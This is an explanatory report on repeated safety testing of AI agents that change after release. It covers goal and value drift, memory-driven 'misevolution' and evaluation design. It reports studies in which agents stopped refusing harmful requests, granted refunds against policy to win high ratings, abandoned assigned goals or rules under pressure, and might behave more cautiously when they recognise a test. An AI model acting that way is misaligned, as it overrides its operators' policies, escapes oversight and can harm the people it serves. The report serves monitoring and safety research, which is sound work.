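# Measuring a Deployed AI Agent's Values Over Time: Repeated Testing, Drift Detection and Memory Rollback

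## Agents that keep changing after release

An AI agent is a software system in which a large language model uses tools to act on someone's behalf, for example by looking up records, running code, sending messages or issuing payments. An adaptive agent is one whose stored state changes with use after release. It may save notes from past work or write small programs to reuse later, and in some products the developer also retrains the underlying model on what users did with it. Developers normally test an agent for safety before release, but if the agent is adaptive, users will go on to use later states that nobody tested. The test therefore has to be repeated to check whether the agent still behaves acceptably. In this report, an agent's values are only its stable tendencies to choose one way when considerations conflict. Repeated testing is meant to detect changes in those values, determine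 when they happened, and judge whether restoring an earlier state would undo them.

Companies already sell agents that adapt after release. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a feature that lets an agent save what it has learned to files, which it and other agents can read in later sessions. The retailer Rakuten's agents made 97% fewer first-pass errors with this feature. Salesforce markets a help agent that builds and deploys new support workflows from its case history, under human controls. Neither company's agents run their own development. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes fully autonomous self-evolution as an aspiration, well ahead of current practice.

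### Four parts and one loop

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey that draws on 683 papers, write the agent at step t as four parts, each of which can change:

A_t = (Θ_t, M_t, T_t, W_t)

Θ stands for the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model turns input into output. M is memory, information the agent saves from past work and reads in later tasks. T covers tools and skills, which are the programs the agent can call and the procedures it has written for itself. W is the workflow, the order of steps and, where several agents cooperate, how work is routed among them. Gao and colleagues divide the agent in nearly the same way, into model, context, tools and architecture.

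A customer-service agent for an online shop, for example, might run on a bought-in model whose weights stay fixed. Its tools are an order database and a refund function. It reads each message, looks up the order, searches its memory and replies. The memory is empty on release day, and the agent may save a lesson there after each closed case.

For example, a customer complains that a parcel came two days late. The agent apologises and refunds the delivery charge, although the customer has not asked for money. The customer leaves five stars. A second step then reads the transcript and rating and proposes candidate lessons, such as "apologise before explaining" and "a refund settles complaints about lateness". A selection rule picks one lesson or none, based on its estimated usefulness and, if the designers included one, a check on whether the agent may adopt it. In this case it picks the refund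 lesson, and the system writes it to memory. A week later, another customer asks only when a parcel will arrive. The search step retrieves the lesson, the model reads it along with the question, and the agent offers a refund that the customer did not request. If that customer is pleased too, the system has more evidence for the same lesson.

The updated agent is A_{t+1} = U(A_t, δ_t), where δ_t is the chosen update and U is the operation that writes it into the agent. Repeating this after every case produces a chain of agents that starts with the one the developers tested, A_0, and continues with A_1, A_2 and so on.

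Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use the refund example in *Your Agent May Misevolve* to show how an agent can go wrong with no attacker involved. Refunds do please customers, but the agent goes wrong when it applies that lesson too widely. Chen and colleagues make the general point that success in one case is evidence that a lesson is useful, but not permission to use it more widely. They also point out that the same sentence has a different effect depending on where the system stores it. "Refund the delivery charge" in the record of one complaint is a fact about that complaint. In memory it becomes advice for similar cases, and as a step in the workflow it would govern every case.

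Two features of the loop make such overreach likely. The first is that, according to Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026), the model must choose what to remember before later tasks arrive, so every saved lesson is partly a guess about future cases. The second is the designer's objective, which Shao's group and Gao's group both define as maximising total usefulness over a sequence of tasks. If the shop measures usefulness by star ratings, an agent that gives money away scores well, and the total doesn't account for the shop's refund policy unless someone adds a term for it.

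The definition of an adaptive agent excludes one that only consults a fixed handbook, however often it does so. An agent becomes adaptive when it can write in the handbook and later act on what it wrote.

### Changes by the agent and changes by its operator

The shop can also change the agent by switching to a newer model, editing the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation) or condensing a memory store that has grown too long. The shop knows when it makes these changes, so it can rerun the safety tests the same day. The agent's own lessons accumulate case by case, without anyone deciding to change the agent.

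Even when developers know the date of a change, they can be slow to notice the harm it does. In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints to three changes the company had made. From 4 March to 7 April, the product ran at a lower default level of reasoning effort. From 26 March to 10 April, once a session had been idle for more than an hour, a bug kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning, which made the agent forgetful and repetitive. From 16 to 20 April, a new line in the system prompt, meant to shorten replies, made the code worse. All three changes were in the product around the model, so they did not affect customers who used the model directly through its API. Because each change affected different users at different times, the combined effect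 looked like a general decline, which Anthropic's engineers at first found hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in user feedback. These faults affected the agent's competence, not its values, but a new line in the system prompt could also change how an agent treats refunds.

Some changes to an agent's memory come from both the operator and an automated process. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced "dreaming", a scheduled process that reads through past sessions and memory stores, extracts patterns and reorganises the memory. The operator decides whether the results take effect automatically or wait for human review. SiliconANGLE (2026) contrasts this with compaction, in which a model condenses one long conversation to the parts it still needs. According to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), Anthropic does not count compaction as agent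 memory and reserves the term for knowledge that comes from experience and persists between sessions. In the shop, a dreaming run might merge forty separate notes about refunds into a single rule. Because the operator requested the job but did not write the rule, a log that records only the operator's own edits would show routine maintenance on that date and nothing about refunds.

### Why a release test expires

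The best-known short statement of the problem is *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, a January 2026 essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. It first describes how language models are usually released. Developers train a model, freeze its weights, evaluate it and deploy it. Freezing the weights makes the evaluation useful because users get the same model that evaluators tested. The result holds until the next version, which evaluators can also test.

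The essay then imagines a coding assistant, CodeBot, whose weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Pre-release tests find that CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known vulnerabilities, and writes secure code by default. Six months of use could undo those findings in several ways, even without an attacker. CodeBot might learn about exploits from security researchers who discuss them for legitimate reasons. It might refuse less often, because users who push back on a refusal often turn out to have a legitimate purpose, and a model that learns from user satisfaction learns to give in. Or it might come to recognise the style of a test and behave more cautiously there than in ordinary work. The essay concludes that the evaluators tested a fixed product, while users rely on a system that keeps changing.

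The release test measured the behaviour of A_0, but users interact with A_t. Nothing guarantees that A_t behaves as A_0 did, so the release test alone cannot establish how the agent in use behaves.

This conclusion is sound, but it gives no reason to think that A_t is worse. A customer-service agent might equally save lessons that make it more careful with other people's addresses, and one new note about parcel sizes should leave nearly all its behavior unchanged. The old test remains partly informative for a while. The essay says an evaluation has a "half-life", but no one yet knows how quickly the results become less informative. Experiments are needed to determine whether agents do get worse. In one, Shao and colleagues found that a coding agent's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4% after it had built up a memory.

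The essay is about changing weights and sets memory aside as the easier case. An operator can delete a harmful document that an agent retrieves, whereas the essay compares removing a harmful pattern from the weights to brain surgery. Chen and colleagues give some reason to doubt that memory is easier to repair, since summaries and rules derived from a bad entry may remain after the entry is deleted. The expiry argument does not depend on which is easier to repair. The shop's model is frozen, but the text it receives with each question includes whatever the memory search has found, and different text produces different replies. Once the agent has saved its first lesson, a test with an empty memory therefore no longer tests the agent that customers use.

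The Initiative also judged that learning like CodeBot's had not reached frontier models at scale and was still some way off. One commercial product already comes close. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor, which makes programming software, retrains its coding model Composer on live users' reactions and can release a new version as often as every five hours. Cursor tests each version before release, so Composer changes in small, tested steps, whereas CodeBot would change continuously.

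The model still moved in a direction that its developers did not want. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it did not write. Training therefore pushed it towards asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, and the share of requests that ended in an edit began to fall. Each question was reasonable on its own, but the developers noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

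### From one test to a series

A snapshot evaluation tests the agent in one state at one time. A longitudinal evaluation repeats the same measurement on successive states of the same agent. Suppose the shop writes 100 test cases about refunds and never alters them. Each week it copies the agent, runs the cases on the copy and then discards it, so that the agent in service saves no lessons from being tested. The result is a series of rates:

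v(t) = cases that state t handles within the refund policy ÷ all cases

The cases have to stay fixed, because otherwise a change in v(t) could come from the cases rather than the agent. Here are invented results, in per cent, for three shops that released identical agents.

| Week | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop A | 96 | 95 | 93 | 92 | 90 | 88 | 87 | 85 | 84 |
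| Shop B | 96 | 96 | 95 | 96 | 96 | 84 | 85 | 84 | 84 |
| Shop C | 96 | 95 | 96 | 84 | 83 | 95 | 96 | 96 | 95 |

All three score 96 on the release test. A second test in week 8 is misleading because A and B have fallen to similar scores and C appears unchanged. The weekly scores show that A has lost a point or two every week, which suggests that many small lessons are adding up. B was steady until its score fell between weeks 4 and 5, so its operator can start by checking the lessons and prompt edits from those few days. C's agent broke the policy in about one in six cases for two weeks and then recovered, too late for the customers it served during that time. A single test in week 4 would also mislead, because it would rank B best just before its score fell and C worst just before its score recovered.

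Claude Code's history was similar to C's. Tests on 3 March and 21 April would have missed all three faults, because the first came before they began and the second after they ended. More frequent testing would have helped only if the tests could detect the faults. Anthropic had spent several weeks testing the prompt line that asked for shorter replies, and its usual evaluations showed no loss. The engineers found the damage when they removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a drop of 3%.

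## What counts as a change in an agent's values

Shop A's agent followed the refund policy in 96% of test cases on release day and in 84% eight weeks later. The agent may now prioritize pleasing the customer over following the policy, which would be a change in its values. But it may only have lost track of what the policy allows, or the shop may have relaxed the policy and forgotten to update the answer key. An operator needs to know which happened before repairing the agent, and the score alone doesn't show it.

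### Values as tendencies to choose

Evaluators can define an agent's values operationally as its stable tendencies to choose when considerations conflict, because they can infer such tendencies from behaviour across many situations. Conflict matters because an agent reveals little by being polite when no other consideration weighs against politeness. An agent that tells a customer an unwelcome truth, however, has put honesty ahead of a good rating. In *Agent-ValueBench*, Dong, Feng and colleagues (2026) base a benchmark on this idea, which they take from psychology, and treat values as priorities that hold across situations. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) similarly describe a latent, stable structure of preferences that shows in a model's judgements across contexts.

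The operational definition leaves open whether anything inside the agent corresponds to the tendency. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) also leaves this open and adopts the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means treating a system as if it had goals because this helps predict what it will do.

For two considerations A and B and a set of situations X in which they conflict, the strength of the tendency at time t is:

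V(t) = average over x in X of Pr(the agent in state t puts A before B in x)

In the shop example, A could be following the policy and B pleasing the customer, and X could be a set of cases where the agent cannot do both. The value has changed if V(t) moves away from its level at release and stays there while the agent has the same relevant facts, instructions and skills. Most of the difficulty is in making sure that those three have stayed the same.

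### What evaluators measure instead

Nobody can test an agent in every situation, so evaluators use narrower measures. Things other than values can move each of them.

| Measure | What evaluators count | What else can move it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Harmful requests that the agent declines | Failure to recognise a request as harmful |
| Obedience under pressure | Tasks in which the agent keeps to a stated rule despite arguments against it | New information in the arguments |
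| Choice between goods | Which of two worthwhile aims the agent favours | The setting in which the choice comes up |
| Loyalty to a goal | Money or effort the agent spends on its assigned goal | Unclear instructions, or inability to carry them out |

A fall in refusals like the one Shao and colleagues found in their coding agent is serious whatever its cause. But the refusal rate does not show whether an agent recognises malware and writes it anyway or no longer recognises it.

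To measure choices between goods, Dong and colleagues wrote 4,335 tasks in which two values pull apart although the task description never mentions the conflict. Each task comes with two model solutions, one favouring each value, and a judge model scores the agent's actions for both. The researchers then use the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of ranking competitors from pairwise contests, to estimate a strength θ for each value:

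Pr(v wins over u) = θ_v ÷ (θ_v + θ_u)

An agent with strength 3 for care and 1 for loyalty would put care first in three conflicts out of four.

Evaluators could also look at what agents write about their values, but the results depend heavily on how they classify the text. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) analyses 54 runs in which models revised their own prompts. In 22 of them, at least one family of core values dropped out at some point. Keyword searches for values can pick up words that are only loosely related. A stricter classification, which counted only values that a model embraced in its prompt, left safety out of Claude's values because Claude's prompts expressed it as a guardrail.

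The choice of baseline also affects how much drift is measured. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), a study of simulated societies of agents with assigned values, compares each persona's position in its first two conversations with its position over the whole history. By the strict criterion, 1.9% of personas drifted when GPT-4o played them and 6.4% when Gemma-4-E4B did. Because the whole history includes the early conversations, this comparison understates any change that comes late.

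### Experiments on goal drift

Arike and colleagues had four models from 2024 manage a simulated investment fund. The system prompt set one goal, either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio, and the two goals called for buying different stocks. Over 30 simulated quarters, the agent received news reports and emails that favoured the other goal but never ordered it to switch. The drift score compares runs with and without this pressure:

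GD = φ_b − φ_e

Here φ_b is the share of the available budget that the agent invests in line with its goal in a baseline run without pressure, and φ_e is the same share under pressure. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2. Negative differences count as zero, so the score measures only movement away from the goal.

When the researchers stated the goal plainly, agents told to maximise profit scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and those told to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. The gap might reflect a preference for low emissions, but the two versions also used different emails and articles, and the researchers could not rule out that these caused it. Most of the drift disappeared when they added that the assigned goal was the agent's "one and only goal".

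In a second set-up, the agent had to pursue profit for a period before returning to its main goal of cutting emissions. Longer periods of profit-seeking, up to 64 quarters, generally led to more drift. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, but after the longest period, and under added pressure, it failed to sell many of those it already held. When the researchers cleared the conversation history but kept the portfolio, drift no longer rose with the length of the period. They suspect that agents copy the pattern of their own earlier actions. Replacing those actions with random text gave results consistent with this explanation, though most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

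Later models resist the pressure much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in the same simulation and found almost no drift under pressure alone. But when these models took over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted, several continued in its direction, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently held to the goal. This matters for adaptive agents because a memory of past work also gives the model a record of earlier behaviour to imitate.

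In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) studied programming instead of investment. Each agent received 12 coding requests in random order and a standing rule that favoured one value over another. The value pairs were data usefulness and privacy, convenience and security, and efficiency and security. One rule, for example, required the agent to send out customer records without anonymising them. The researchers tested rules favouring each value in a pair, with and without code comments arguing against the rule. These comments ranged from a colleague's friendly tip to a notice that auditors had found a critical breach. Three models did ten runs in every condition, and the researchers used a pattern search to check each piece of code for violations.

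Whether the agents broke the rule depended largely on which value it opposed. GPT-5 mini almost never broke the rule against anonymising when there were no comments, but almost always broke it by the end when comments argued for privacy. When the rule put efficiency ahead of security, GPT-5 mini's violation rate under pressure reached 100% by the ninth request. Agents rarely broke the rule when it protected security. Grok Code Fast 1 was an exception on privacy. Under pressure, it sometimes sent out personal data despite a rule to anonymise it, and wrote in its messages that it did so to keep the data useful.

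The drop in these agents' obedience doesn't mean their values changed. The most natural reading of GPT-5 mini's results is that it ranked security above efficiency from the start, and the comments gave it reasons to act on that ranking. A stable value can therefore cause an obedience score to fall. The experiment also does not fully separate values from beliefs, since a comment about auditors gives the agent new information about the consequences of its code. All three goal-drift studies measure behaviour within a single continuous run, so none of them shows a change that would carry over into later runs.

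### Changes that resemble a change in values

An agent may break a rule because it has lost the skill to follow it. Saebo and colleagues used a judge model to separate deliberate violations from failures of capability. When the code contained no comments, GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 increasingly broke the rule that favoured convenience, but the judge found no sign that they meant to. Menon and colleagues similarly found that some agents identified the correct goal and put new money into the right stocks, but did not sell the old ones. The shop's operator can give the agent tasks that need the same skill but involve no conflict, such as finding the delivery date and quoting the rule that applies. If the agent fails those too, its refund decisions are weak evidence of its priorities.

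Facts in memory can also become inaccurate. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* how repeated summarising can gradually distort what an agent has stored, which they call semantic drift. They distinguish it from procedural drift, in which the agent reinforces a poor way of working. Suppose the shop's agent remembers that customers have 30 days to return goods when the limit is now 14. It will approve refunds the policy forbids, even though it is trying to follow the policy. If the test case states the 14-day limit, the agent should refuse those refunds again.

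Personalisation is a real change in behaviour that somebody asked for. For example, a regular customer may tell the agent to skip the apologies and always offer a replacement before a refund. It helps to check whether the customer was entitled to ask for this change and whether the agent applies it only to them. If the agent starts pushing replacements on everyone, it has turned one person's preference into a general priority.

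The agent's overall refund rate can rise when nothing about the agent has changed. Say it refunds 10% of complaints about lateness and 80% of complaints about damage. If 10% of complaints are about damage, it refunds 17% overall. If a careless courier raises that share to 40%, the overall rate becomes 38%. The shop therefore needs fixed test cases as well as records of live work, or at least separate refund rates for each kind of complaint.

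### Three agents that refund more

An agent may refund more because the policy changed. Suppose the shop used to allow refunds of the delivery charge only when a parcel was three days late, and now allows them after one day. Under the old answer key, the agent seems to break the policy more often, although it follows the current policy as faithfully as it followed the old one. The shop can check by putting the old policy into the test case. An agent whose priorities are unchanged should return to its old decisions. If it still refunds one-day delays, the new policy cannot be the whole explanation.

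A harder case is an agent with the same preferences and new beliefs. Customers sometimes ask for a refund because a parcel never came, although the courier recorded it as delivered. Let p be the chance that such a claim is honest, H the harm of turning away an honest customer, and L the loss from paying a dishonest one. An agent that weighs these costs refunds when

p × H > (1 − p) × L, that is, when p > L ÷ (H + L)

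If H and L are equal, the agent refunds when p is above one half. Suppose it learns that the courier's scanner often records deliveries too early, and its estimate of p rises from 0.2 to 0.8. It then begins to approve claims it used to reject, although H and L have not changed.

The shop can also use the formula to test whether the agent's values have changed. It can write versions of the case that state different chances of an honest claim, from 5% to 95%, and find the chance at which the agent starts to give refunds. New beliefs about couriers should leave that point at 50%. If it has moved to 20%, the agent now treats turning away an honest customer as four times as bad as paying a dishonest one. The test works only if the agent uses the stated chance rather than one based on its memory, so the shop should also ask it what chance it used.

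The most difficult case is an agent that gives more refunds because it has learned that they please customers. At first, this is only a new belief. Cases where a refund would please the customer but the policy forbids it show whether the agent's values have changed too. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a benchmark for risks from agents' memories, describes an agent that remembers giving full refunds for lost parcels and extends them to customers who signed for their goods. If the shop's agent used to refuse such refunds and now gives them, even when the test states the policy and the agent can repeat it correctly, it has begun to put pleasing customers ahead of the policy. Under the operational definition, this counts as a change in values once it lasts and appears across many cases.

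The shop released a refund agent that put the shop's policy before pleasing customers, and the agent now does the reverse. The shop needs to know this even if the agent has always wanted high ratings and has only found a better way to get them. The economist Gary Becker argued that fixed tastes provide a general framework for explaining behaviour. *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (Bradley, 2009) examines a model in which every change of preference comes from new information while fundamental beliefs and desires stay fixed. The refund agent may well fit that model. Whether a value has changed therefore depends partly on which considerations the evaluators chose to set against each other, and they should name these before testing begins.

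Shao and colleagues' experiments included service agents with memories of this kind, and their models gave no unsafe answers without memory. This comparison shows that memory caused the behaviour, but not whether it did so by changing the agent's beliefs or its priorities. The shop would therefore still need to test the cases where following policy conflicts with pleasing the customer.

### From changed answers to changed values

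The full inference from changed answers to changed values has five premises:

1. The agent's answers differ from its earlier ones by more than chance.
2. The tests and the scoring are the same as before, so the difference comes from the agent.
3. Differences in skill, information and instructions do not explain it.
4. The tests represent the situations in which the agent works.
5. A lasting shift in what the agent chooses across those situations is a change in its values.

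Models answer inconsistently enough that an apparent change in their answers may be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 to pick emojis for short texts, five times each, with little randomness in the settings. More than half the items received inconsistent answers. The researchers argue that answers scatter around a stable centre, so evaluators should compare whole distributions. Emoji choices are weak evidence about values, but the advice is sound, and the same researchers followed it when they put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models. Models' answers to questionnaires designed for people also shift with the wording and order of the options.

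Other things can change even when the wording of a test stays fixed. The policy may have changed, as in the refund example, or the judge may be a newer model that grades more strictly. The shop can control for this by running a checkpoint of the release-day agent alongside the current one, on the same day and with the same judge. If only the current agent gives the new answers, the difference comes from the agent. This comparison requires the original model, which may no longer be available if the shop rents it from another company.

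Philosophers of economics have long objected that choices alone do not reveal preferences, because choices also depend on beliefs. Berneman's *A Critique of Hausman's Interpretation of Revealed Preference Theory* argues that choices would not reveal preferences even if we could take beliefs as given. The tests above address ordinary confusion about facts well, but evaluators can only answer Berneman's stronger claim by saying that they have ruled out the explanations they thought to test. The third premise is therefore never certain, though it becomes more plausible with each rival explanation that fails.

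The fifth premise may look like the theory that preferences are only patterns in choice, which Beck (2024) argues against in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*. The operational definition is less open to Beck's objections because a tendency includes what the agent would choose if it had other information, as well as what it did choose. The test with stated chances of honesty would make no sense if a tendency included only actual choices.

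### Does a model have values apart from its context?

The most damaging evidence is against the fourth premise. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving a life or receiving money. They gave the models the same pairs with no stated setting and while the models were writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. On average, 60.8% of the 50 outcomes changed rank between at least two settings. The researchers also calculated exchange rates, or how much of one outcome a model would trade for another. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across settings was 2.47 times the lowest. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death in a given world region for six of seven regions, compared with none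 when no setting was stated.

The same experiment gives two reasons to doubt that a model's values are only a product of the context. First, the models ranked the outcomes in broadly the same order across settings, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 (1 would mean an identical order). Second, the shifts were systematic. In a companion test in which models compared countries, all five favoured countries of the Global South more when writing a video script. If a model's choices vary with the setting in a regular way, evaluators can measure the tendency in each setting and see whether it changes over time. But they cannot assume that a result from one setting applies to another. A test written as an exam question supports few conclusions about an agent that answers angry emails. Leaving the setting out does not help, because Trhlik and colleagues found that the neutral version behaved like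 one more setting, and often an unusual one.

The objection is stronger for adaptive agents. If the shop's model is frozen, only its context, including its memory, can change its answers, so the model's values cannot have changed. But customers deal with the whole agent, and Dong and colleagues found that the surrounding software matters about as much as the choice of model. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran in the agent system OpenClaw instead of a minimal set-up, conformity rose from seventh to second place among its values. In another test, they gave GPT-5.4 a written skill with a new ranking of five moral values, and it followed that ranking exactly when run inside the coding agent Codex. Neither test changed the model's weights. The shop should therefore attribute the change to the agent in its current state and say where it observed the change. It could report that the agent, with its present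 memory, now breaks the refund policy in 16% of test cases when answering customers' messages, up from 4% at release.

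## What repeated safety tests of adapting agents have found

The refund agent's decline from 96% to 84% is an invented example, but researchers have measured real declines in experiments. They let agents learn from a series of tasks and tested their safety before, during or after. Most of the agents became less safe, including many that had learned only from harmless tasks, while a few became safer. The experiments differed in how fast safety declined and whether the decline stopped.

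### Before and after a period of learning

Shao and colleagues use the word "misevolution" for learning that leads an agent to unintended harm. Their coding agent ran on Qwen3-Coder-480B, an open-weight model. It went through three rounds of learning on 50 ordinary software problems and summarized its experience as written strategies. The researchers then gave it 160 requests for malicious programs such as viruses and ransomware, once with no memory and once with the strategies in its prompt. GPT-4o scored the answers. With the strategies, the refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of answers that counted as successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The remaining quarter of the answers given with the strategies received middle scores, for code that was irrelevant or worked only in part.

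The second prompt included the strategies and also told the agent to use them to complete the current task, so some of the lost refusals may come from that instruction rather than from the memory. When the researchers told the agent to treat its memories as reference material and decide independently, refusals recovered to 66.9%, so the wording around a memory affects how much harm it does.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested a wider range of models. Seven models, with their weights fixed, built up memories from harmless tasks, either 812 web tasks or 269 simulated household tasks. The researchers measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful tasks an agent carries out, on three benchmarks: BrowserART (100 harmful browser tasks), the web portion of Agent-SafetyBench (657 cases) and SafeAgentBench (269 hazardous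 household instructions). The table gives these rates, in per cent, before and after learning.

| Model | BrowserART | Agent-SafetyBench | SafeAgentBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0 → 50.0 | 56.9 → 63.6 | 21.2 → 29.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0 → 23.0 | 34.6 → 37.7 | 30.1 → 39.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0 → 61.0 | 39.7 → 42.5 | 24.5 → 36.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0 → 53.0 | 45.9 → 51.1 | 25.3 → 28.6 |
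| Qwen3-32B | 62.0 → 76.0 | 51.8 → 54.2 | 20.1 → 27.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.0 → 73.0 | 56.2 → 58.1 | 20.4 → 29.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 → 77.0 | 56.6 → 58.4 | 15.6 → 21.2 |

The rate rose in all 21 comparisons, though some of the rises were small. Claude's on BrowserART amounted to six tasks. The agreement across models is more convincing than any single figure, but the 21 results are not independent, because the seven models faced the same tasks and the same judge. The size of the rise also varied by benchmark, from 6 to 14 points on BrowserART and from 1.8 to 6.7 on Agent-SafetyBench. Both before and after learning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the safest of the seven models on the two web benchmarks and the least safe on household tasks. An operator therefore cannot assume that a model that is safe in one kind of work will start out safe in another.

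### Slow decline, sudden step and plateau

Shao and colleagues repeatedly tested the safety of two models during training with Absolute Zero, a method in which a model sets itself coding problems, solves them and learns from the results. The method changes the model's weights and uses no memory. Both models were versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters. They trained for 200 steps, and every 10 steps the researchers gave them harmful requests from HarmBench, a set of 400. The share of safe answers drifted downwards over the whole run. Safety can fall even when the problems a model sets itself contain nothing explicitly harmful.

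A slow decline is hard to see from one test to the next. One of the published 7-billion-parameter models trained with Absolute Zero gave safe answers to 59.5% of the HarmBench requests, down from 64.0% before training, which is 18 fewer safe answers. If that drop were spread evenly over 20 tests, it would be less than one answer per test, and an operator who compared each result only with the previous one would probably never react. To catch such a decline, the operator needs to compare every result with the release-day baseline and decide in advance how large a total loss is acceptable.

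The sudden drop in safety occurred in a simulated customer-service desk. One copy of Qwen2.5-72B played the customers and another served them. After each of 100 rounds, a rater's score and comments went into the service agent's memory. Every 10 rounds, Shao and colleagues gave the agent 10 test queries. The safety of its answers changed little until round 60, when it collapsed. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and that it then began to treat refunds as a way to earn high ratings.

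The set-up may have made it easy for one case to have such a large effect. The agent's prompt listed how often each type of action had succeeded, so if the agent had rarely given refunds before, a single success could make them look like its best option. The evidence for this shape is also weak, because it comes from one run with so few queries per test that each one moves the rate by ten points.

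If the agent's behavior does change suddenly, the interval between tests determines how long the harm can go unnoticed. With a test every ten rounds, the agent could give out bad refunds for most of those rounds before anyone knew. A shop could shorten the delay by running an extra test whenever the agent saves a lesson about money. Shao and colleagues could find the cause of the change because they had logged the interactions between the last good test and the first bad one.

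In one part of their study, Zhao and colleagues tested agents that used a memory system called ReasoningBank and kept adding lessons as they worked. They repeated the household safety test every 20 steps and the web tests every 10. Attack success rose sharply in the early steps and then levelled off, and it did not return to its original level for any of the seven models.

The plateau may not be quite flat. In a longer run of more than 800 steps, the attack success rate of Qwen3-32B on Agent-SafetyBench rose from about 52% to over 55%, or roughly 20 more of the 657 cases. A change that small would be difficult to notice in a shorter run. Zhao and colleagues describe it as a continuing decline in safety, with minor fluctuations.

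If an agent's behaviour degrades early and then levels off, a shop that first tests it after a month of use would see steady results and take the degraded behaviour as normal. To avoid this, the shop needs a result from before the agent saved its first lesson and several more from the first days of use. It can then test less often, but results from the long run suggest that it should not stop.

Shao and colleagues contrast gradual damage through weights with abrupt damage through memory. Zhao's results do not fit this division, because those agents also learned through memory and none collapsed suddenly. The plateau probably occurred because the agents read only three entries for each task, however large the memory grew. Once the memory held three relevant entries for a task, further experience changed the prompt less. In the service simulation, by contrast, the agent adopted one rule that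 it could apply to nearly every query. If this explanation is right, the shape depends on what an agent stores and how much of it reaches the prompt. An operator is unlikely to know this in advance and should plan for all three shapes.

An average can also hide large losses in a few agents. The evidence for this comes from studies of lost competence, not lost safety. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) reports that agents with growing memories lost an average of only 2.3% on earlier tasks, and 0.7% when the system protected memories that had proved reliable. But Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, found that a minority of learning histories accounted for most of the loss. They froze the memories and skills of simulated trading agents at six points and retested the same ability each time. With one skill-writing method, SkillOpt, the loss exceeded that of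 an agent without learning by an average of 0.5 on the benchmark's scale, but by 5.2 in the worst tenth of outcomes. If safety behaves in the same way, a small average decline across many copies of an agent could come from a few copies that became much less safe while the rest hardly changed. An operator with many copies should therefore track each copy's results separately over time.

### Why harmless experience can make an agent less safe

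Zhao and colleagues attribute the decline to execution bias, meaning that an agent that stores lessons from finished tasks stores advice about how to act and hardly any about when to refuse. One instruction in the household tests is to pour water on an alarm clock and turn it on. The memory supplied three lessons for this task: concentrate on the objects the task needs, locate an object before using it, and don't worry about a few unnecessary steps. All three are sensible, but here they help the agent carry out a dangerous instruction.

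To check this explanation, three annotators read cases in which an agent had answered safely without memory and unsafely with it, and assigned each case one main cause. In 45% of the cases for GPT-4o on BrowserART, the memory contained an action that is safe in its original setting but dangerous in the new one, such as lighting something. In 50%, it contained a general procedure, such as opening a container and placing an object inside. In the other 5%, it mainly helped the agent produce its answer in the right format, so that it could complete a task it had previously failed.

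Formatting accounted for a larger share of the household cases, ranging from 17.9% with Qwen3-32B to 38.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. An agent has not refused a harmful task if it fails because its answer is in the wrong format. When memory corrects the format, the attack success rate rises because the agent is more competent, though its priorities may not have changed. The rises in the table therefore overstate how far the agents' values changed, although the extra harm is real.

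Longer prompts can also make models perform worse, whatever they contain. To test whether length explained the decline in safety, Zhao and colleagues removed the retrieved lessons and lengthened the system instructions by the same amount. GPT-4o's attack success rate on BrowserART was 37% before learning, 51% with the lessons and 38% with the longer instructions. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the figures were 48%, 64% and 49%. The decline therefore depends on the content of the lessons and not just the length of the prompt.

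One weakness of the control is that GPT-4o wrote the extra text by elaborating the existing instructions, including their constraints, which may itself have encouraged caution. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate in the household fell from 30.1% to 26.8% with the longer instructions. Lessons of equal length on an unrelated subject would have been a better control.

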